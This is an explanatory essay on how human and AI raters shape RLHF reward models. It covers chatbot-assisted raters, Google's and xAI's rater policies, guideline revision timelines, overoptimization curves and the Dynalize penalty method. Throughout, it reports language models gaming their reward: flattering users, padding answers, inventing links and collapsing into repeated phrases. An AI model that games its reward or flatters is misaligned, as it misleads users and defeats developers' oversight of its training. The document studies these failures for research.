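Usually only a few people judge each comparison, and they may use different AI models. But a reward model learns from many comparisons. If AI models tend to rate the same phrasing or layout highly, that pattern will appear throughout the data as though many people had arrived at it separately.

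Some contractors might ask ChatGPT to judge its own replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that a model used as a judge can favor features of its own writing and pass them on to the model being trained. If ChatGPT flatters users and doesn't mark replies down for it, a rater who copies its verdict will approve more flattery.

Agreement rates and calibration questions are poor ways to detect raters who rely on chatbots, because two raters who consult the same chatbot will often agree, and the chatbot may know the expected answers.

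OpenAI's projects employ contractors to check other contractors' work. These reviewers look for signs of AI use, including repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and unusually fast completion. An internal document tells them to judge the overall pattern and bars them from using AI detectors, which it describes as unreliable. They also may not use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. If they suspect someone, they must not explain why, because "it is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for".

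That secrecy makes the checks harder to evade, but it also makes it harder for wrongly accused contractors to defend themselves. Punctuation and repeated words can reveal AI use only in written critiques. A contractor who asks a chatbot which reply is better and then selects it leaves no such trace, and can wait a few minutes before submitting.

AI assistance can improve ratings when the developer plans for it, as in Skywork's experiment. But if raters hide their use of AI, the developer can't separate their ratings from the rest or check them for errors typical of the AI model.

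A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst one. A few raters who do this weaken the training signal only slightly. If careful raters choose the better reply 75% of the time and 5% of the pool reverses its choices, the better reply still wins 72.5% of the time, and the reward gap between the two replies shrinks from 1.10 to 0.97. Raters who copy an AI model, by contrast, can teach the model being trained something new.

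### Google's rule against skipping

In December 2024 Google changed what contractors evaluating its Gemini models' answers should do when they didn't understand a prompt. The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. TechCrunch discovered the change in internal guidance, and Engadget described it in *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*.

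Under the old rule, contractors were supposed to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new rule, they were not supposed to skip prompts that needed specialized knowledge. Instead, they were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they did not know the subject. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

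One contractor objected that skipping a task was meant to improve accuracy by passing it to someone better qualified. A Google spokesperson replied that the new rule should not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only what they understood, which could include formatting. Google added in a written statement that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content.

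Both positions are reasonable, and the effect depends on what Google does with the notes. Suppose three doctors and seven people without medical training score two answers about a drug on a five-point scale. One answer is well written but gives the wrong dose, while the other is plain and correct.

| Who gives the score | Well written, wrong dose | Plain, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2 | 4 |
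| Everyone else | 4 | 3 |
| Average if only doctors rate | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Average if all ten rate | 3.4 | 3.3 |

In this invented example, the incorrect answer wins when everyone rates, even if all seven nonspecialists honestly judge only the writing. Google could avoid that result by recording style and accuracy separately and leaving accuracy blank when the rater doesn't know whether the answer is correct. If Google combined the scores and ignored the notes, a polished answer would gain the most on the subjects that the fewest raters understand.

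Google also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that, taken together, they help it measure how well its systems work. If so, unlike InstructGPT's raters, these contractors did not supply a training reward. Their scores could still influence a model indirectly if Google used them to decide which version to keep.

Google did not explain in these statements why it had changed the rule. One plausible reason is that it wanted some kind of rating on every prompt, since a skipped task has to wait for another rater. The change also lets Google collect ratings on more subjects without finding more specialists. It seems unlikely to be a response to an exploit, because it makes raters rely more on the surface of an answer.

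### Ten minutes for each task

The Guardian interviewed 10 current and former employees for a September 2025 investigation that described the pace of work at GlobalLogic. In the text reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a rater named Sawyer describes having to finish dozens of tasks a day, with 10 minutes for each, and says the pressure led to anxiety and panic attacks. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* quotes the investigation's finding that raters worked in silos and faced "tighter and tighter deadlines".

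Ten interviews are too few to show what is typical of the workforce. The Guardian reported that thousands of people were rating and moderating Google's AI products through GlobalLogic. According to Fortune (2025), a union had estimated the number at about 1,800 in a February 2025 complaint to the US labor regulator. The complaint accused GlobalLogic of illegally stopping workers from discussing their pay and of firing a worker who had started such conversations.

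A deadline can change what raters reward even if the written guidelines stay the same. The programming raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment also had 10 minutes for each task, and they missed many faults. Google's tasks differ from those in the experiment, but a contractor with 10 minutes faces a similar choice between checking an answer and trusting how it looks. The contractor may also be working on an unfamiliar subject, since the new rule discourages skipping tasks.

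Developers can collect more ratings by giving raters less time for each, but this may backfire when errors are hard to find. Suppose that 30% of raters notice a false statement within 10 minutes and 60% notice it within 20. With 1,000 paid hours, a developer could collect 6,000 quick ratings or 3,000 slower ones. Most of the quick ratings would favor the false answer, while most of the slower ones would favor the correct one. For errors that raters can see at a glance, the extra 10 minutes would help very little, so the 6,000 quick ratings would be more useful.

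### xAI replaces generalists with specialists

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took almost the opposite approach to subject coverage. On the evening of Friday, September 12, 2025, it began laying off at least 500 people from the data annotation team behind its Grok chatbot, according to a Business Insider report summarized in Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). xAI calls these workers AI tutors. The internal email, which Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* quotes, said the company no longer needed most of its generalists and would give priority to specialists. Membership of a Slack channel for annotators fell from 1,500 to just over 1,000.

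In a post the next day, reproduced in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025), xAI said its specialists were "adding huge value" and that it would immediately expand their team tenfold. It was hiring in science and engineering, finance, medicine, safety and other fields. Neither the post nor the quoted email mentioned an exploit or any other fault in Grok's answers.

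The tutors also did more than compare answers. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* describes them as xAI's largest team, which categorized raw data and added context to it. It is therefore unclear from the layoffs how many of the people who rated Grok's answers left.

Specialists should catch more errors in their own field, but they have no obvious advantage in spotting flattery, and a doctor rating a legal answer is effectively a generalist. Dividing a pool by subject also leaves fewer people to judge each kind of answer, so each person's habits count for more. A pool of 1,000 spread evenly over 25 fields has 40 people in each. People with the same professional training may also share a taste for technical language that ordinary users find hard to follow.

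Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reported in June that xAI had paused hiring for the specialist team because of regulatory scrutiny and changing market conditions, while continuing to recruit elsewhere. If the report is accurate, xAI changed course on the makeup of its rater pool twice in nine months, for reasons that had little to do with how well the raters did their work.

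### A proposal to look for the effects of distress

Sawyer's account suggests that working conditions may affect the ratings as well as the raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to look for this effect. They hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer replies that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional approval and are slow to suggest a practical next step. A developer could mistake the result for ordinary sycophancy.

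In the simplest model, a fraction *f* of ratings comes from people under strain, and strain raises their chance of preferring the comforting reply by δ. The overall preference for that reply then rises by *f* × δ. If 20% of ratings come from strained raters and strain raises their chance of preferring the comforting reply by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47.

Shared conditions would also make the workforce less informative than the same number of independent raters. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Both calculations use illustrative numbers because nobody has measured these quantities among people who rate AI replies.

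The proposed audit would give models 200 prompts, divided equally among traumatic events, loneliness, neutral questions, and borderline cases where a model might either refuse or offer support. Researchers would sample at least five replies to each prompt and measure how soon and how often the model offers approval, and how much advice follows. If the hypothesis is right, the extra approval should appear mainly in replies to people in distress, whereas a generally friendly style should make a model somewhat warmer in all four categories.

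That pattern would not prove that strained raters caused it, since a company might deliberately train a model to be especially comforting in a crisis. The planned pilot would only check whether the measurements work, using three versions of the open model Tulu 3 from successive stages of training. A direct test needs companies' private records of what each rater had read and how that person's choices changed over time.

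Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material, and much less comes from people who compare chatbot replies. Strain could also affect ratings. An exhausted rater might choose at random, like the contractor who told 404 Media they paid no attention to the results, or use AI for what another contractor called "a little boost".

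## How long a revision takes and how fast a model adapts

OpenAI has not said how long it took to write Project Lily's instructions against flattery. A long delay does the most harm if the policy keeps training on the old ratings. If training has stopped, a slow revision postpones the next model but doesn't let the current one learn the exploit further. New ratings can arrive quickly, although collecting them is a separate step from revising the guidelines. OpenAI's 2019 summarization project collected ratings continuously while the policy trained, and Anthropic and Meta later collected them in weekly batches.

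### The stages of a revision

A developer removing an exploit by changing its rater guidelines has to notice the exploit, agree on what is wrong, rewrite the guidelines, recalibrate raters, collect new ratings, retrain the reward model and resume training the policy. No developer has published a timeline for one complete revision. The figures below come from several projects, including Meta's Llama 2 (2023), a family of openly released language models.

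| Stage | Published timing |
|---|---|
| Notice the exploit | About two days after the GPT-4o update; often only after training had ended in OpenAI's 2019 project |
| Agree on what is wrong | None |
| Rewrite the guidelines | Within about a month of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 |
| Recalibrate raters | The first weeks of a typical six-week contract |
| Collect ratings | Weekly batches at Meta and in a typical contract |
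| Retrain the reward model | No clock time; 19 times during each online run in OpenAI's 2019 project |
| Train the policy again | About 18 to 37 hours for the largest Llama 2 model |

The last figure is the 200 to 400 training steps Meta reports, multiplied by its average of 330 seconds a step. It covers only the reinforcement learning stage. Meta used a simpler method in earlier versions. It generated several answers to each prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and trained the policy to imitate it.

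Agreeing on what is wrong can take several rounds. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual procedure in annotation projects. Several people label the same documents, and the organizers measure how often they agree and rewrite the guidelines where they are ambiguous. The organizers can retrain people who join later and do badly on a practice set, but the paper favors improving the guidelines. Agreement can't reveal a bias that all the raters share, so someone other than the raters may have to decide that flattery is a fault.

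Recalibrating raters and collecting ratings also depend on when people are available. According to Lambert, buyers have to book work in high-demand fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and vendors plan their workforces weeks or months in advance. In a six-week contract, the buyer hopes to see the new data improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. A team without a working training pipeline may miss that target and spend the last weeks buying ratings of outputs from models it doesn't trust. The fastest delivery schedule in Lambert's account, which is current to 2026, is weekly.

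### Weekly ratings at Anthropic and Meta

In 2022 Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly once a week for about five weeks. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters compared answers from the latest policies, and Anthropic trained new reward models and policies on these comparisons and its older data. The five weeks produced 22,000 comparisons, or about 4,400 a week. Anthropic called this "online" training, but it was closer to batched collection because Anthropic trained a new policy in each round.

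Anthropic's light instructions, which largely let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, probably helped it move quickly. About 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the early data. Researchers and raters agreed on 63% of comparisons, which, after correction for chance, implies a shared judgment on only about a quarter of them.

Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. For helpfulness, raters chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the *more* harmful reply, which then became part of the conversation. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful answers to dangerous requests. Early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

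Anthropic traced this habit partly to how it had set up the rating task, and planned to have raters choose the best reply in future. In the meantime it trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which partly solved the problem. All the comparisons from the five weeks of rapid updates were about helpfulness, so they didn't include the task Anthropic had decided to change.

Fresh ratings improved the policy in a controlled test. Anthropic trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of outputs from its original model and another on the same number from a mixture of older and newer models. Raters clearly preferred the second policy. But the rater pool had changed during the project, and Anthropic thought the pool's quality had probably improved, so newer outputs may not explain the whole gain.

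Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches. Lambert counts 14 stages of collection, which would make the average batch about 100,000 comparisons, more than 20 times Anthropic's weekly total. Meta trained five successive versions with RLHF. Before training each new version, it gathered ratings of the latest one, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy's outputs change. Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model for each.

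Frequent updates can also damage abilities that a developer isn't watching. Meta trained the third version only on answers from the second, then read its output and found it had become worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions solved the problem.

As with OpenAI's copying summarizers, new ratings under the same guidelines can't remove an exploit that raters approve of. Anthropic had told its raters that "lying isn't helpful" but had not expected them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. If a policy had learned to invent links, another week of ratings from the same people would have recorded more approval of them. Anthropic would have had to revise the guidelines to tell raters to open each link and mark down answers with links that failed.

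### How far a policy moves between ratings

In the 2019 summarization project, Ziegler and colleagues used at most 60,000 ratings in a run of two million summaries, or one rating for about 33 summaries. The ratio worsened as training went on. After a fraction *x* of the run, their schedule called for this share of the ratings due during training:

$$1 - (1 - x)^2$$

Halfway through the run, raters should have supplied 75% of the ratings. The last 200,000 summaries accounted for 1%, or at most 600 ratings, which is at most one for every 333 summaries. The researchers timed the 19 retrainings of the reward model by the number of ratings, so retraining also became rarer toward the end, when the policy had usually moved furthest from its starting point.

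A bug in the same project shows how quickly a policy can follow a bad reward. The policy was being trained to continue book passages in a positive tone, but a code change reversed the reward, so the policy received a higher reward for text that the reward model predicted raters would dislike. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting, so the output stayed fluent.

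The guidelines had told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, but the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run. They later suggested giving every rater a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to halt the production line.

Researchers measure how far a policy has moved because the number of answers per rating is not a reliable guide to how hard the policy is exploiting its reward model. A policy can change a great deal over few answers if each one has a large effect on training. At 512 answers a step, Meta's reinforcement learning stage used about 102,000 to 205,000 answers, far fewer than its 1.4 million comparisons.

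### The point at which more training hurts

The usual measure of that movement is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log ratio that developers penalize during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the square root of the KL divergence, *d*, as the distance from the starting point.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" examines how answer quality changes as training moves a policy further from its starting model. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the raters with a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used its judgments on 90,000 pairs of answers to train other reward models, most of them much smaller. They then trained policies against these models and used the large model to score the results.

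For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed this curve:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the drift penalty. The score rises with distance at first, but as *d* grows, the β term reduces the benefit of each further step and eventually makes it negative.

The peak is where the slope is zero:

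$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0$$

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

The score falls back to its starting level when log *d* = α/β. At that point, *d* is about 2.7 (*e*) times the distance at which the score peaks.

Gao and colleagues published their fitted constants only as graphs, so the example below uses invented values of 0.5 for α and 0.2 for β. These values put the peak at *e*^1.5, or about 4.48.

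| Distance *d* | KL divergence | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.72 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.67 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −0.62 |

A developer watching only the trained reward model's score would see it keep rising beyond 4.48. By 12.18, the policy has lost all of its improvement, and by 15 it is worse than before training.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could train further against them before quality fell. Policy size mattered less, and policies with 1.2 billion and six billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues warned against extending this result to models that can deliberately manipulate the reward, which theirs could not.

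Some developers train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found, with GPT-4 as the judge, that the same curve fits these methods. Correcting for length during training did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### Why distance matters more than days

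Fresh ratings allow a policy to train further before quality falls. Suppose a developer divides a total distance *d* into *k* equal parts and retrains the reward model on new ratings after each one. If every part follows the original curve, the total gain is

$$k \times \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

In the example, a policy that moves 12.18 units against a single reward model gains nothing. Retraining the reward model once, at the halfway point, raises the gain to 1.69, and retraining it three times, at equal distances, raises it to 3.38. The formula has no term for time, so each retraining could take a week or a year without changing the result, as long as the policy doesn't train in the meantime.

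In batched training, the policy doesn't change while the developer rewrites the guidelines, so the developer should limit how far the policy moves between checks. Gao and colleagues found that without a drift penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If distance is measured as the square root of the KL divergence, a run twice as long moves the policy about twice as far. If the human work is slow, the developer can plan shorter runs.

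In online training, the policy keeps adapting while developers rewrite the guidelines. Ziegler and colleagues' system paused when ratings fell behind schedule, but it would not have paused for faulty guidelines, because raters following them would still have supplied ratings. A developer training at Meta's speed could complete between 14 and 27 reinforcement learning runs in the three weeks it might spend revising its guidelines. After OpenAI moved to batched collection in 2020, its developers no longer had to revise guidelines while the policy was adapting.

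Once a model is released, users encounter the exploit every day, even if training has stopped. The developer may have to restore an older version before it starts revising the guidelines, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

The formula for repeated retraining assumes that α and β stay the same each time, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds with small models and a larger reward model in place of human raters. Quality improved, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round. A little overoptimization remained after the fourth round with every method.

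They also compared ways of resuming policy training. Restarting each round from the original pre-RLHF model was the safe choice, because policies that carried over earlier training often failed to recover if they had overoptimized early on. A developer that has corrected its guidelines should therefore be wary of continuing from a policy that already has the exploit, even though restarting discards useful training.

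In both projects, the simulated rater's verdict counted as true quality. With human raters, the score in Gao and colleagues' curve corresponds to the raters' approval. If raters overvalue flattery, more frequent retraining will produce a policy that pleases them more reliably, partly by flattering them.

### What to do with the old ratings

*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) distinguishes between clarifying a guideline and contradicting it. Earlier ratings remain valid after a clarification, but after a contradiction someone must review, correct or discard them, which makes the project longer and more expensive. "Prefer the clearer answer, for example one without jargon" would usually be a clarification. "Prefer the shorter answer when both are complete" contradicts the old ratings if raters had been rewarding length.

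Wolf and colleagues got their best results by training each reward model on the data from every round. But their simulated rater applied the same standard throughout, so its old ratings stayed valid. When the guidelines or the raters change, a reward model trained on all the data keeps part of the old preference, and the correction can take weeks.

Suppose a developer has 60,000 old comparisons between padded and concise answers, and raters chose the padded answer in 65% of them. Under the new guidelines, they choose it only 25% of the time. The developer would need 36,000 new comparisons just to bring the combined preference for padding down to 50%. Collecting them at Anthropic's 2022 pace of 4,400 a week would take more than eight weeks, even though the raters changed their behavior on the first day.

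Discarding those 60,000 comparisons would let the new standard take effect sooner, but the reward model would at first have little training data on padding. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance. Old comparisons that padding did not influence can stay.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) lists re-rating under updated guidelines among the standard remedies for poor data. Re-rating corrects the old ratings, but the rated answers still come from earlier policies. Rating the current policy's answers is likely to be a better use of limited rater time, because Meta found that reward models need examples of a new policy's output to stay accurate.

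Some projects can convert old labels automatically. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) recommends having a procedure for this when annotation rules change, and warns that teams may otherwise lose much of their data. Conversion is straightforward if a new rule merges two categories. It is harder for a preference recorded without a reason, because the developer doesn't know whether the rater chose an answer for its length or its accuracy. Written reasons, such as those NVIDIA collected for HelpSteer3, would help, as would a record of which version of the guidelines each rater used.

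### Penalties written during training

A method published in October 2026 replaces most of the human stages with language models. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, call it Dynalize. It leaves the reward model in place and subtracts points for bad habits as they appear:

$$\text{reward} = r - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties the answer triggers})$$

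Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their reward scores, looks for faults in those the reward model scores highly, and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model then checks every answer against the list. The system removes any penalty that no answer triggers during a step. Training doesn't pause for any of this, and a new penalty applies from the next batch. With 512 answers a step, the policy produces 2,560 answers between reviews.

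The researchers tested Dynalize on replies from a mental health counselor and on short stories. The preferences behind the counseling reward model came from clinical psychologists' judgments. Each run lasted 200 steps. Language models then judged the results on separate benchmarks, scoring counseling from 1 to 6 and stories from 0 to 100.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Score at the end |
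|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. About 60% of counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, benchmark scores peaked higher and fell much less.

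Baldo and colleagues also tried the more familiar remedy of retraining the reward model on the failures they had found. To the original set of roughly 30,000 comparisons, they added about 15,000 pairs that ranked a reply with none of the penalized habits above a reply with one, then trained a new policy. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as the old one on ordinary test comparisons (78.6% against 78.5%). The extra pairs came from an AI judge's verdicts, so the experiment did not test retrained human raters. It does show that a developer can correct known exploits and still face different ones in the next run.

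Dynalize can act only after a habit has appeared in the policy's answers. The penalty that mentions "Okay, so" arrived at step 47, after the policy had written about 24,000 replies. The method also suits exploits that are visible in the text, because its instructions require each penalty to describe a flaw that a judge can recognize from a single reply and its conversation. A judge can spot a repeated opening this way, but would need outside knowledge to catch a wrong drug dose.

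The largest gain in the counseling results, 1.14 points, was on a measure of whether replies sounded natural and unformulaic. Clinical accuracy and competence rose by only 0.19 points. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, although two other models confirmed the counseling result. No people rated the final replies. The judge's instructions for the counseling benchmark included guidelines on length, which may have favored Dynalize because the policy trained without penalties wrote longer replies.

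Some penalties may also have discouraged good counseling. Five of the 20 penalized explaining too much, such as describing how an exercise affects the nervous system when the patient hasn't asked. These five overlap, even though the researchers used a second check to remove duplicates, and a reply could lose half a point for each one active at the time. Some patients want to know why an exercise works, and the reward model may have favored explanations because psychologists did.

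Dynalize is fast partly because it penalizes the policy for a habit without waiting for a person to agree that the habit is wrong. But training could pause for clinicians to decide on the penalties, since reading 20 short penalties would take them far less time than rating thousands of replies.
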